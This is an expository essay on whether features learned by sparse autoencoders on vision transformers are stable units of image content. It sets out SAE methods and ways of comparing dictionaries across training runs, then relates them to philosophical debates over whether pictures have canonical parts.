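# Whether features learned by sparse dictionaries in vision models are stable units of image content

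## How a dictionary is learned from a vision model, and what a stable unit would be

Sparse dictionary learning methods rewrite a neural network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The most widely used of these methods for interpreting large models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. An SAE trained on a vision model typically extracts thousands of directions, many of which respond to things a person can name, such as fur, the contour of an object or the colour brown. Researchers call these directions features and often treat them as the parts or properties into which the model divides an image. However, training a second SAE on the same data yields a partly different set of features. If the features reflected how the model itself divides images, they should not depend on the random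 numbers used to start the SAE's training.

### From an image to tokens

Most of the models in question are vision transformers, whose design goes back to *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A transformer takes a sequence of vectors as input, so the model first cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, 768 numbers in the "Base" size. The model adds a second vector to each of these to encode the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence, and the final state of that vector represents the whole image.

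Twelve layers then update the sequence. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between positions, and a small feedforward network processes each position separately. A token is the vector that a layer holds for one patch or for the whole image. A layer's tokens together are its activations, which a dictionary decomposes.

The base version of SigLIP, which like CLIP was trained on images with their captions, divides a 224-pixel-square image into 196 patch tokens. DINOv2, which was trained only on unlabelled images, uses smaller patches and produces 257 tokens for the same image, including one class token. A version with four additional "register" tokens, which do not correspond to any patch, produces 261. Because attention mixes information across positions at every layer, a token deep in the model carries information from well outside its own patch.

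### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

Each of the 768 coordinates of a token is the output of one neuron. Interpreting these neurons one at a time works for some but fails for many, which are called polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example comes from *Zoom In*, an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, and is a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The same essay traces how one such mixture arises. A middle layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons are more common in the deeper layers of InceptionV1.

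The proposed explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The drawback is interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the features take only values of zero or more. If one feature is active with strength t, projecting onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the original exactly. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and no decoder can tell the result from an empty input.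 Superposition is therefore useful only when few features are active together.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with one neuron, rotating the feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Superposition depends on the angles between feature directions, and the neurons are just one choice of coordinates.

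The assumption behind most dictionary work is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it for a token x with d coordinates. The token equals zD, where D is a list of m directions of length one and z is a list of m coefficients, under three conditions:

- m is much larger than d;
- no two directions have a cosine above some small ε in absolute value;
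- at most k coefficients are nonzero, with k much smaller than m.

By a classical bound, the largest absolute cosine between any two of m directions in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), so ε can't be smaller than this. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.036, an angle of 88 degrees, which allows every pair to be nearly orthogonal.

Some direct evidence supports the additive half of the hypothesis. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision transformer's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum approximated its vector for a picture containing both. Across ten such examples, the effect was significant in the model's representation and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples are weak evidence for a claim about all image content, and additivity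 alone does not show how many directions there are. DINOv2 also does not fit the near-perpendicular ideal well. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 directions on it and found more strongly overlapping pairs than the ideal allows, along with signs that the representation is partly dense. They propose a different geometry, in which concepts are regions around typical examples.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the three conditions are at most necessary for a decomposition to be meaningful, since it can be overcomplete, nearly perpendicular and sparse without any of its directions matching something a person would recognize.

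### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a token x into a code z, a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the token. With tokens and codes written as rows, the basic version is

z = ReLU((x − b)E + β)

x̂ = zD + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and β are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. D is the dictionary, and its rows are the atoms. A feature is an atom together with its coefficients over all tokens, so it has both a direction and a pattern of where it is active. At each token, a feature contributes its coefficient times its atom. Ablating the feature means subtracting that contribution and then running the rest of the model.

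Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make a loss small over many tokens. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values multiplied by a constant λ, which pushes coefficients towards zero but also makes the remaining nonzero ones too small. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty, so its loss is the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each token and sets the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest coefficients across a batch of n tokens, so that a complicated token can use more atoms than a plain one. After training, a fixed threshold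 replaces this selection, and coefficients below it are set to zero. An SAE that uses thresholds during training as well is called a JumpReLU SAE.

Some atoms, called dead atoms, permanently stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of atoms could become dead in SAEs trained on language models if nothing prevented it, and they reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE. Dead atoms matter when counting how many features two runs share.

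SAEs vary widely in how sparse they are, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another. The DINOv2 dictionary of Fel, Wang and colleagues allows about 8 active atoms per token out of 32,000 and still accounts for more than 88% of the variance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used the sum penalty to train SAEs with 6,144 atoms on a middle layer of DINOv2, and an average of 552 atoms, about 9% of the dictionary, were active on each token.

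A low loss also doesn't show that the atoms are the right ones. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited atoms and one active atom per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible token its own atom, but it would have no structure worth studying.

### A token as a sum of three atoms

Suppose tokens had four coordinates and the dictionary five atoms. The labels are invented for the example.

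- fur: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- brown: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- contour: (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)
- shadow: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- grass: (0, 0, 0, 1)

A patch on the outline of a brown rabbit might have the token (2, 1, 0.3, 0.4). This token equals 2 × fur + 1 × brown + 0.5 × contour, so its code is (2, 1, 0.5, 0, 0).

An encoder whose weights copy the atoms would compute the token's dot products with the five atoms as 2, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. TopK with k = 3 keeps 2, 1 and 0.5 and reconstructs the token exactly. A plain ReLU with no offsets would keep all five numbers and return (2, 1, 0.6, 0.8), which counts the last two coordinates twice. An offset of −0.4 on shadow and grass sets both to zero and makes the reconstruction exact. The penalty shrinks the coefficients even when the right atoms are active. With λ = 0.2, the loss is smallest at coefficients of 1.9, 0.9 and 0.4, each 0.1 too low.

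The same token has other exact codes. Two fur, one brown, 0.3 shadow and 0.4 grass also reproduce it, but this code uses four atoms instead of three, and its coefficients add up to 3.7 instead of 3.5, so sparsity rules it out. If the dictionary gains a sixth atom, "brown fur", pointing along (2, 1, 0, 0), the token needs only two atoms, brown fur at about 2.24 and contour at 0.5, and the coefficients add up to 2.74. By the SAE's own standard this is the better description, so a dictionary can contain atoms that are intelligible but compound. Whether it is also the better account of the image depends on how often brown and fur appear separately, which can't be determined from a single token.

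### The wider family

SAEs are one way among several to factor a table of activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, put them into a single formula with three older methods. Stack the tokens as the rows of a table A, their codes as the rows of Z and the atoms as the rows of D. Every method in the family looks for the Z and D that make

‖A − ZD‖²

as small as possible, and the methods differ in what they permit. In k-means each code has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a token is replaced by its nearest typical example. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular atoms of length one and allows coefficients of either sign. Non-negative matrix factorization requires that both codes and atoms contain no negative numbers. An SAE requires that a small neural network compute the code from the token, with at most K nonzero entries.

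K-means would represent the rabbit patch with a single atom for the combination of brown, fur and contour. PCA would represent it by its position along a few broad axes of variation shared by all tokens. The activations are the same in each case, so some of the apparent structure in the model comes from the constraint each method imposes.

The idea that such factors are parts is older than SAEs. In the late 1990s, proponents of non-negative matrix factorization presented it as a way to learn the parts of objects. On photographs of faces, it produced atoms that looked like mouths and noses, while PCA and a relative of k-means produced whole faces. They attributed this to the ban on negative numbers, which stops atoms from cancelling each other, so a whole can only be built by adding pieces. They also warned that the method would not find parts in some image collections, such as those showing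 objects from very different viewpoints.

SAEs became the dominant method largely because they scale. They are trained the same way as other neural networks, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues found that on four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than variants of the older factorizations at equal sparsity. However, the older methods gave more repeatable dictionaries. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) reasonably conclude that SAEs are one of many possible designs and should not be treated as the default unit of analysis.

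### How to compare two dictionaries

The atoms of an SAE have no fixed order. Atom 17 of one run may correspond to atom 4,002 of another, so a comparison must first pair them up. The usual method is Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that carries it out. It gives each atom of one dictionary exactly one partner in the other, and picks the pairing π with the highest average cosine:

agreement = max over π of (1/m) Σ cos(Dᵢ, D′π(i))

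A value of 1 means that the two dictionaries are identical except for the order of their features. Fel, Lubana and colleagues use this quantity to measure stability and report values around 0.5 for one common SAE type on DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung subtract it from 1 and report the result as a distance.

Hungarian matching maximizes the total cosine similarity, so an atom does not always get its nearest neighbour. Suppose atom A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two candidates, and atom B has cosines of 0.85 and 0.3. Both atoms are nearest to the first candidate, but Hungarian matching gives it to B and the second to A, for an average of 0.825. A faster procedure lets each atom take its nearest neighbour even if another atom has already taken it, for an average of 0.875. In practice the choice matters little. On a small language model, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different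 Features* (2025) shows that the two averages follow nearly the same trends, with the nearest-neighbour average slightly higher. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), switching between the procedures left the set of matched features almost unchanged, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

The cosine between matched features is meaningful only relative to the value expected by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and the best of 32,000 random candidates reaches roughly 0.15. A matched cosine of 0.5 is therefore well above chance, but the two directions are still 60 degrees apart. The chance level rises if the activations lie far from the origin, because the directions towards them are then all similar. Brzozowski and Chung grouped DINOv2 tokens into clusters and found an average cosine of 0.298 between the cluster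 centres, which fell to −0.001 after they subtracted the mean token. Without that subtraction, the offset from the origin can make agreement figures too high, regardless of the features.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two features, and features with the same direction can still be active on different patches. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the correlation between the coefficients of matched atoms over many inputs, using the same matching. This correlation can be low even when the atoms agree, because the encoder predicts the code in one pass and can predict it badly.

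Li shows how direction and activity combine. Take what a feature adds to every token and subtract what its match adds. The squared size of the difference, relative to that of the first feature's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two atoms, ρ the cosine of their coefficients over all tokens (a close relative of the correlation), and r the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. If the atoms are identical and the sizes equal, but the coefficients overlap only at ρ = 0.5, the result is 1: the discrepancy is as large as the feature itself. A high atom cosine would have hidden this completely.

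All of these measures have two limits. One-to-one matching fails when another run splits a feature across several atoms, so "brown fur" in one dictionary will seem poorly matched in a dictionary that has separate atoms for "brown" and "fur", even though nothing is missing. Agreement at the end of training is also weaker evidence than it looks if the runs began from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung use a separate term for runs that start apart and move together. Agreement suggests that the data shaped the atoms only if the runs converged in this way.

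### Four claims about a feature

Discussions of SAE features often conflate four claims: that a feature recurs across training runs, that it has a clear meaning, that it cannot be split further, and that the model uses it. None of these guarantees the others, and a feature would have to satisfy all four to be a stable unit of image content in the sense that the comparison with parts suggests.

PCA shows that components can recur without being meaningful. On fixed data it returns the same components every time, apart from their signs and barring exact ties, but many of them have no evident visual meaning. Atoms with clear meanings might also fail to recur. One run might divide dog tokens by breed and another by body part, so that every atom had an obvious name but few had a counterpart in the other run. The brown-fur atom has a clear meaning and could recur in every run, but it still splits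 in two.

A feature's meaning is easy to misjudge. For each ImageNet class, Fel, Wang and colleagues typically found one DINOv2 feature active on the object, such as a rabbit, and another active everywhere except on the rabbit, but only in pictures that contain one. The second feature's meaning is closer to "not here, but somewhere in this picture" than to "background", the label anybody would give it after looking at where it is active. This is hardly a part of the image in any ordinary sense, but the feature does matter for classification.

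Use is a separate matter again, because a direction can be present in the activations, and easy to describe, without affecting anything the model does later. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels:

1. the representation carries some information about the feature;
2. a decoder of a stated kind can read its value accurately;
3. the method has recovered the feature's actual direction;
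4. the reconstruction can stand in for the original activations without changing the model's behaviour;
5. intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the expected way;
6. the account predicts new cases to which nobody fitted it.

Researchers usually cite recurrence as evidence for level 3, which theorems guarantee only under strict conditions. Use belongs at level 5. None of the six levels requires that a person can name the feature or that it is the smallest piece available.

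Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Retraining from a new seed tests whether a feature recurs. Annotated images and human judges test what it means, and a larger dictionary can reveal that it splits. Ablation tests whether the model uses the feature, but it would give a positive result for a brown-fur feature even if brown and fur were the real units.

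## Philosophical arguments over whether pictures have canonical parts

Asking whether brown and fur are the real units of a rabbit patch assumes that image content has real units. Sentences do have such units. "John loves Mary" divides into "John" and "loves Mary", and "loves Mary" divides again into "loves" and "Mary". The strings "John loves" and "John … Mary" also occur in the sentence, but they make no contribution of their own to its meaning. Philosophers call this privileged division a canonical decomposition and its pieces constituents. (Leask and colleagues use "canonical" similarly for SAE features, to mean a set that is unique, complete and indivisible.) The dispute over whether pictures also have a canonical decomposition predates SAEs, and the usual answer has been no.

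### Fodor's argument

The best-known argument for that answer comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in the essay "The Revenge of the Given" (2007) and the book *LOT 2* (2008). He contrasted discursive representations, such as sentences, with iconic ones, such as photographs. He held that each part of a picture of X is itself a picture of a part of X, and called this the picture principle. For example, every scrap of a cut-up photograph of a person still shows some of the person or some of the background. Balog (2009), in *Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content*, points out that an arbitrary stretch of the sentence "There were twelve apostles", by contrast, need not represent anything. The word "apostles" contains "post", for instance, but the sentence is not about a post.

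The picture principle does not rule out canonical parts by itself. Lande (2023), in *Pictorial syntax*, shows that Fodor needs two further assumptions, which are the fourth and fifth steps here:

1. A canonical decomposition privileges some ways of dividing a representation into constituents over others.
2. Sentences have one, since "loves Mary" is a constituent and "John loves" is not.
3. Every part of a picture depicts part of the scene (the picture principle).
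4. Any collection of picture parts, however scattered, depicts the collection of things that those parts depict.
5. Every part that has content is a constituent.
6. Therefore every division of a picture yields constituents, and no division is privileged.

On Fodor's view, pictures are complex but unstructured. He was willing to say either that pictures have parts but no constituents or that all of their parts are constituents.

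Blumson (2014), in *Depiction and Composition*, collects several arguments by other philosophers for similar conclusions. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson observed that many different jigsaw puzzles could be made out of a map, and that no puzzle could be said to have all and only the map's basic units as its pieces. Roger Scruton denied that a painting divides into grammatically significant parts. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi asked whether a uniformly coloured region of a map consists of its left and right halves or its top and bottom halves. The jigsaw argument is only about basic units, so a map could have countries as privileged parts and still have no smallest pieces. Scruton's claim is stronger and would exclude the countries too.

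Fodor also thought that icons do not sort what they show into individual things. His example is a photograph of three giraffes in the veldt, which equally shows a family of giraffes and an odd number of Granny's favourite creatures. Nobody can use the phrase "three giraffes" without the concepts of three and giraffe, but a camera can take the photograph without any concepts, so the sorting comes from the viewer. Labels for learned features, such as "fur" and "contour", also come from a viewer, who looks at the patches where a feature is active and picks a word.

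Fodor wanted to explain early vision, the fast stage of processing before people recognize objects. If the brain stored a scene as a list of descriptions, a scene with more items would need more descriptions and take longer to search. Psychologists call this an item effect. In Balog's example, checking a written list of a university department's members for someone with red hair takes longer the more members there are. With a group photograph, one could lay a filter over the print that passes only the colour of red hair, and the check would take about as long for 25 people as for 5. Fodor claimed that some early visual processing shows no item effect. His main example was an experiment in which people fuse two arrays of thousands of random dots into a single scene with depth.

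### Parts that explain what the whole depicts

Lande grants for the sake of argument that every part of a picture has content, even a part made of scattered pieces, but he disputes the assumption that every part with content is a constituent. (Tyler Burge, another philosopher of perception, instead rejects the assumption that scattered parts have content.) For Lande, a constituent must help explain what the whole picture depicts. Some parts do this, while others only inherit their content from how someone has already divided the picture.

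His main example is a toy grammar for line drawings of solid blocks, adapted from computer vision research of the 1960s and 1970s. The basic elements are straight lines, which meet in four types of junctions (forks, arrows, Ls and Ts). Junctions whose lines form a closed loop make a region, which depicts a visible surface, and adjacent regions make a set, which depicts a body. A single line can depict a convex edge, a concave edge or an edge where one surface hides another, so three separate lines could depict 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of edges. When the same three lines meet in a fork, a competent viewer finds only a few combinations admissible, because the rest don't correspond to corners that a solid block can have. An analysis that mentions lines but not junctions cannot explain why the other combinations are inadmissible. The junction is therefore a better candidate for a constituent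 than an arbitrary set of three lines, even though both have content.

Different divisions can also give the whole picture different contents. Lande takes an example from Song-Chun Zhu and David Mumford, in which one pattern can be analyzed either as one thing passing behind another, like a wire behind a telephone pole, or as two things meeting end to end in a single layer, like two corkscrews facing each other on a counter. Both analyses satisfy the picture principle and divide the pattern into parts with content, but the pattern depicts a different scene under each. This contradicts the implication of Fodor's conclusion that the choice of division makes no difference to content.

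A grammar should also distinguish combinations that belong to a system from those that do not, and sceptics have doubted that pictures allow this. John Haugeland wrote that with photographs every shape is allowed. Lande replies that two natural photographs glued side by side usually look like a collage rather than a third photograph, so freely recombining images does not always produce another image of the same class. The sceptic can answer that even random noise might be an accurate photograph of a blizzard. Lande treats this as an open empirical question, since people can also make sense of ill-formed sentences given enough context.

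The resulting structure differs from that of language because every line in a finished block drawing belongs to two junctions, one at each end, whereas two separate phrases in a sentence cannot share a word. A grammar can also be "flat", dividing a picture directly into lines or pixels, and still privilege that division over the rest. Being flat therefore does not rule out a sparse dictionary, which does not group its atoms into larger units.

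Lande claims that pictures can have a syntax, not that all of them do. The block grammar covers only a small class of drawings, and researchers wrote its rules by hand. Newer image grammars handle photographs, but almost all of them assign probabilities to many possible divisions, so a division of a photograph is likely to be privileged only to a degree. Elisabeth Camp raises a deeper worry, that the boundaries of pictorial parts may come from boundaries in the depicted scene. People would then work out what the picture shows before dividing it, and the syntax would explain nothing. Lande answers that this assumes, without argument, that people can interpret a picture without using its structure. His reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the structure explains the interpretation or the reverse. *Compositionality in Visual Representations and the Hardwiring of Our Visual System* (2025)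 argues against Lande that icons combine without any grammar, in the way that parts make up an object, by general rules about parts, wholes and connection.

Blumson replies that the jigsaw argument would prove too much, because the same doubt can be raised about language. Willard Quine asked what could make one of two grammars right if both generate exactly the same sentences, but one divides a sentence into AB and C and the other divides it into A and BC. Few philosophers of language now think there is no answer, because linguists have further evidence that favours one division. Blumson argues that the constraints that settle how sentences divide also pick out non-arbitrary divisions of pictures, and he develops this argument for chess diagrams and maps.

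He considers requiring a theory to state the content of every picture correctly, but finds this constraint too weak. A theory could meet it by listing the pictures one at a time, which would reveal nothing about their structure. Requiring finitely many axioms does not help, because the single axiom that each picture represents what it represents would cover them all. A theory can therefore be correct about every whole picture without identifying its parts. In dictionary learning, Gao and colleagues' hypothetical SAE with one atom for every possible token fails for the same reason.

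In Casati and Varzi's theory of maps, as Blumson presents it, the basic unit is everything on a map that has one shade, however scattered, rather than one of several adjoining pieces. On a world map, all the blue forms one unit, and the map is accurate only if the places that the blue regions stand for are ocean and the other places are not. Colours work like predicates and regions like names. This answers their own question about left and right halves, since neither half is a unit.

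### Bound together or stored apart

The arguments so far concern spatial pieces, but in *Perceptual Pluralism* Quilty-Dunn distinguishes icons from sentences by how icons represent properties. The part of a photograph that shows the left side of a checkered collar shows its shape, texture and tone all at once. The word "checkered" represents only a texture, not what has it, where it is or what shape it has. According to Quilty-Dunn, sentences, unlike icons, break down into recombinable parts that can each stand for one property, one location or one individual. He leaves open whether people can cut icons up spatially in any way they like, and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

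In place of constituents he offers what he calls the coordination model, which he developed in *Syntax and Semantics of Perceptual Representation* (2017). An icon is a set of primitive parts, and each primitive part fixes values along several continuous dimensions at the same time. A pixel of a colour photograph is a convenient example. It has a horizontal and a vertical position, a hue, a saturation and a brightness, so it works like a point with five coordinates:

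(x, y, hue, saturation, brightness)

No piece of the pixel carries the hue alone.

The model limits the picture principle, which cannot hold for parts of every size, since a molecule of ink depicts nothing, as Fodor conceded in a note. This also weakens the jigsaw argument for digital photographs, because the pieces of a puzzle with one pixel per piece have a stronger claim to be basic units than those of any other puzzle. If Lande is right that a flat division is still a structure, then even an icon of Quilty-Dunn's kind has a canonical decomposition into pixels, but it has none into properties, which is what SAE features are supposed to be.

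Clarke (2021), in *Mapping the Visual Icon*, argues that early human vision does separate properties. His evidence comes from experiments in which people search for the odd one out among many items. A red circle among green circles stands out at once, whether there are three green circles or thirty. Fodor and Quilty-Dunn explain results like this by saying that early vision works like a photograph. But when only a combination of properties distinguishes the target, such as a grey horizontal line among lines that are grey or horizontal but not both, people take longer as the number of items grows. Clarke argues that if each part of the early representation contained colour and orientation bound together, the odd combination should stand out as easily as the odd colour.

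People's errors also suggest that the visual system registers colour and shape separately and then joins them, sometimes wrongly. In a study by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt, people briefly saw three coloured letters, such as a blue T, a green X and a red O, while attending to something else. They often reported wrong pairings, such as a blue O, and were much less likely to report a colour or a letter that was not there. In another experiment, people shown S shapes and triangles reported dollar signs, having combined an S with one side of a triangle. Such errors would be hard to explain if every representation of a colour already included a shape.

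Clarke proposes instead a set of analogue maps, one for each type of property. Each map is laid out like the visual field, and at each location some quantity rises and falls with the property it represents. He compares this to a map of the United States on which states with more reported cases of Lyme disease are a deeper blue. The spatial layout explains why people mix up the properties of neighbouring items more often than those of distant ones. The graded quantities explain why an item stands out only if it differs enough from the others, and why a long line stands out among short ones more readily than a short line among long ones. Each point on a map represents the amount of one property at one place, but it is not a small picture of what is there. Clarke therefore argues against the picture principle itself, at least as an account of early vision.

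Clarke (2023), in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind*, extends the attack with the example of a football scorer who pours a glass of water into a team's bucket for each goal. The bucket is an analogue representation because the amount of water mirrors the number of goals. But half a glass does not represent half a goal, because the system's function is to represent whole goals, so the water divides into privileged chunks. The scorer could also start with a full bucket and remove a glass for each goal. The water would still mirror the score, but a smaller part of it would represent a higher score, so its parts would not represent parts of what the whole represents. Maley (2023), in *Icons, magnitudes, and their parts*, reaches the compatible conclusion that the principle is true of only some analogue representations and is less interesting than philosophers have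 supposed.

A defender of Fodor could accept separate maps and make the weaker claim that any collection of points from any of the maps still represents some part of the scene. Clarke responds with an illusion in which thin lines join pairs of dots into dumbbells, and people see fewer items even when they try to ignore the lines. Clarke concludes that early vision must group properties into whole objects across the visual field. If it represents a brown triangle at the lower left and a grey splodge at the upper right, "brown triangle" is a constituent of the representation but "brown … splodge" is not, just as "John … Mary" is not a constituent of the sentence.

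This last argument is less secure than the ones from search and errors. Quilty-Dunn thinks perception produces two kinds of representation, icons and sentence-like representations of objects, and he could assign the grouping to the second kind. The illusion would then show that some visual representations have constituents, but not that icons do. The errors in pairing letters with colours are harder for him to explain, because they suggest that the supposed icons store colour and shape separately.

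### Parts that depend on a viewer

Piotr Kozak, in *Thinking in Images* (2023), defends canonical parts with a theory modelled on measurement, which Vernazzani outlines in *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition*. Kozak rejects the picture principle outright because he thinks many pieces of an image represent nothing. He proposes that an image supplies rules of construction and properties that stay constant under those rules, and that a viewer uses both to identify what the image is of. The basic units are the properties that the rules single out for this purpose, not lines or dots, and they change with the context because the rules do.

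Vernazzani agrees that images have canonical parts but traces them to human perception. He cuts up a seventeenth-century portrait of Saint Augustine arbitrarily and argues that the pieces no longer represent anything, because a viewer cannot use them to single out any item. Recognition comes in degrees, so one viewer may see an incunabulum (a book printed before 1501), another a book, and a third only some object.

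Fodor could reply that a strip of the saint's robe depicts a strip of robe whether or not anyone can tell. This works if depicting requires only the right relation between the strip and the scene, but not if it requires that a viewer can recognize something. Philosophers of pictures disagree about which is required, so Kozak's first step will not persuade everyone. Another drawback of the proposal is that if recognition fixes the parts, people who recognize different things divide the same image differently, so parts are canonical only for a certain kind of viewer. A dictionary atom that is easy to name could be a unit in this sense even if the vision model makes no use of it.

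### Regions, object parts and properties

None of these philosophers was writing about sparse dictionaries, so applying their views to them takes a further argument. Using ideas about public pictures to describe internal representations is normal practice, and *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation* cites Fodor's principle as an example. According to Balog, the principle is reasonably clear for a painting, whose parts are areas of canvas, but harder to apply to a mental representation, which is an event in a brain. Most arbitrary pieces of such an event are too small or too scattered to represent anything, so anyone who applies the principle there has to say which pieces count. The same is true of a vision model, where a "part" of the activations might be one token, one of a token's 768 coordinates, or one direction in the space that these coordinates span.

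The word "part" covers at least three things even for an ordinary photograph of a brown rabbit on grass:

- **Regions of the picture.** Scissors can divide the print into quarters, and the upper left quarter might show half an ear and some grass.
- **Parts of the depicted object.** The rabbit has ears, feet and a tail, and it would have them if nobody had photographed it.
- **Properties.** The rabbit is brown, furry and near the middle of the frame. No cut with scissors separates its colour from its position.

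Fodor's picture principle and the jigsaw argument are about regions. Lande's junctions and surfaces are also spatial pieces, but he argues that only some pieces match the structure of the depicted object. The dispute between Quilty-Dunn and Clarke is about properties.

An SAE comes closest to separating properties because an atom is a direction in activation space, not a region of the image, so the picture principle does not apply to it directly. If "brown" is a direction with 768 coordinates, the first 384 do not depict half of the brown, or the brown in half of the picture. A vision model could therefore have one privileged set of directions even if Fodor is entirely right about photographs, and it could have none even if Lande is entirely right.

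The principle does apply to a dictionary learned from raw pixels, where each atom is a list of pixel values that a computer can display as an image. The mouths and noses that non-negative matrix factorization produced were pictures of parts of a face. The comparison between SAE features and the parts of an image is appealing partly because of such cases, but an atom in a deep layer of DINOv2 cannot be displayed this way. Researchers know it only through the patches on which it is active.

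The closest thing a vision transformer has to regions is its grid of patches, which divides the image into pieces. The grid is privileged for the model, which receives the image only as patches, but it is unrelated to the content, and the edge of a patch can run through an eye. The tokens also soon stop obeying the picture principle, because attention mixes information between them. A token at the edge of the frame then carries some information about the middle, so cutting it out would not isolate what the edge of the picture shows. The features that Fel, Wang and colleagues found active everywhere except on the object depend on this mixing.

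Two of the philosophical proposals come much closer to what an SAE does. A feature's coefficients over the patches of one image form a grid with one graded number at each location, as in Clarke's analogue maps. A feature resembles Casati and Varzi's units even more closely. Each of their units consists of everything on the map that has one colour. The atom corresponds to the colour, and the coefficients show where it applies. Quilty-Dunn's model, the natural alternative, would describe a token as a point with values on many dimensions at once, and nothing in the token would stand for brown alone.

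Which of these descriptions is correct affects what a dictionary can discover. If a vision model stores properties separately, as Clarke thinks human vision does, a good method could find those separate properties. If the model stores them bound together, a "brown" atom might still be a useful axis for describing the tokens, as latitude is for describing places, even though the model does not handle brown on its own. Clarke's evidence comes from people, so it cannot settle the question for DINOv2 or CLIP, but it suggests that it would help to find performance that depends on one property and not another, and errors in which the model assigns a property to the wrong object.

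The resemblance to language is weak in how parts combine. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) gives the usual statement of compositionality, that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words combined differently. An SAE combines atoms only by adding them, and the order of addition makes no difference. If the vector for a whole image were the sum of atoms for elephant, ball and pink, it would describe a pink ball beside an elephant and a pink elephant beside a ball equally well. Separate patch tokens partly solve the problem, because pink can then appear at the ball's location. A compound atom for "pink ball" would also solve it, but pink and ball would no longer be separate units. The additivity that Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues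 observed for an elephant and a pink ball is compatible with either kind of atom.

Research on neural networks has paid more attention to this problem of binding than to the picture principle. The 2025 paper contrasts work on the mechanisms that binding would require with Ellie Pavlick's argument that large language models can already encode symbols. It finds that both need interpretability research to establish whether a network's representations are systematic. Whether a network binds properties is a different question from whether a dictionary is unique, because a network could bind properties perfectly even if two SAEs identified different properties in it.

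Balog observes that a patch of canvas in Leonardo's *Last Supper* depicts the eyes of Judas only because of the rest of the painting, and that a matching patch elsewhere might depict the markings on a snake. What a part depicts can thus depend on the whole. An SAE by design gives an atom the same direction wherever it is active. Researchers usually also assume that the atom has the same meaning everywhere, but this is an empirical claim, and it could be false even of an atom that every training run recovers.

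### Content and vehicle

Quilty-Dunn distinguishes a representation's content, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the thing that does the representing. The sentence "This is a tiger" and a photograph of a tiger can be about the same animal, but one vehicle consists of words and the other of coloured dots. In a vision model, the vehicle is the activations, and the content is whatever they represent about the image. Fodor argues from parts of the vehicle to parts of the content, and it is easy to lose track of which one a claim about canonical parts concerns.

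A picture's vehicle, such as an image file, can have privileged directions when its content has none, and content can have clear units that the vehicle lacks. A colour photograph on a computer typically stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. These three directions have a special status in the file because the software reads and writes them separately, but nothing in a picture of a brown rabbit privileges them. A program could convert every pixel into one brightness value and two colour differences, with no loss apart from rounding, and the photograph would show the same rabbit. An encrypted file of a chess diagram is the reverse case. The diagram has obvious units, such as pieces and squares, but no stretch of the encrypted file stands for the white queen.

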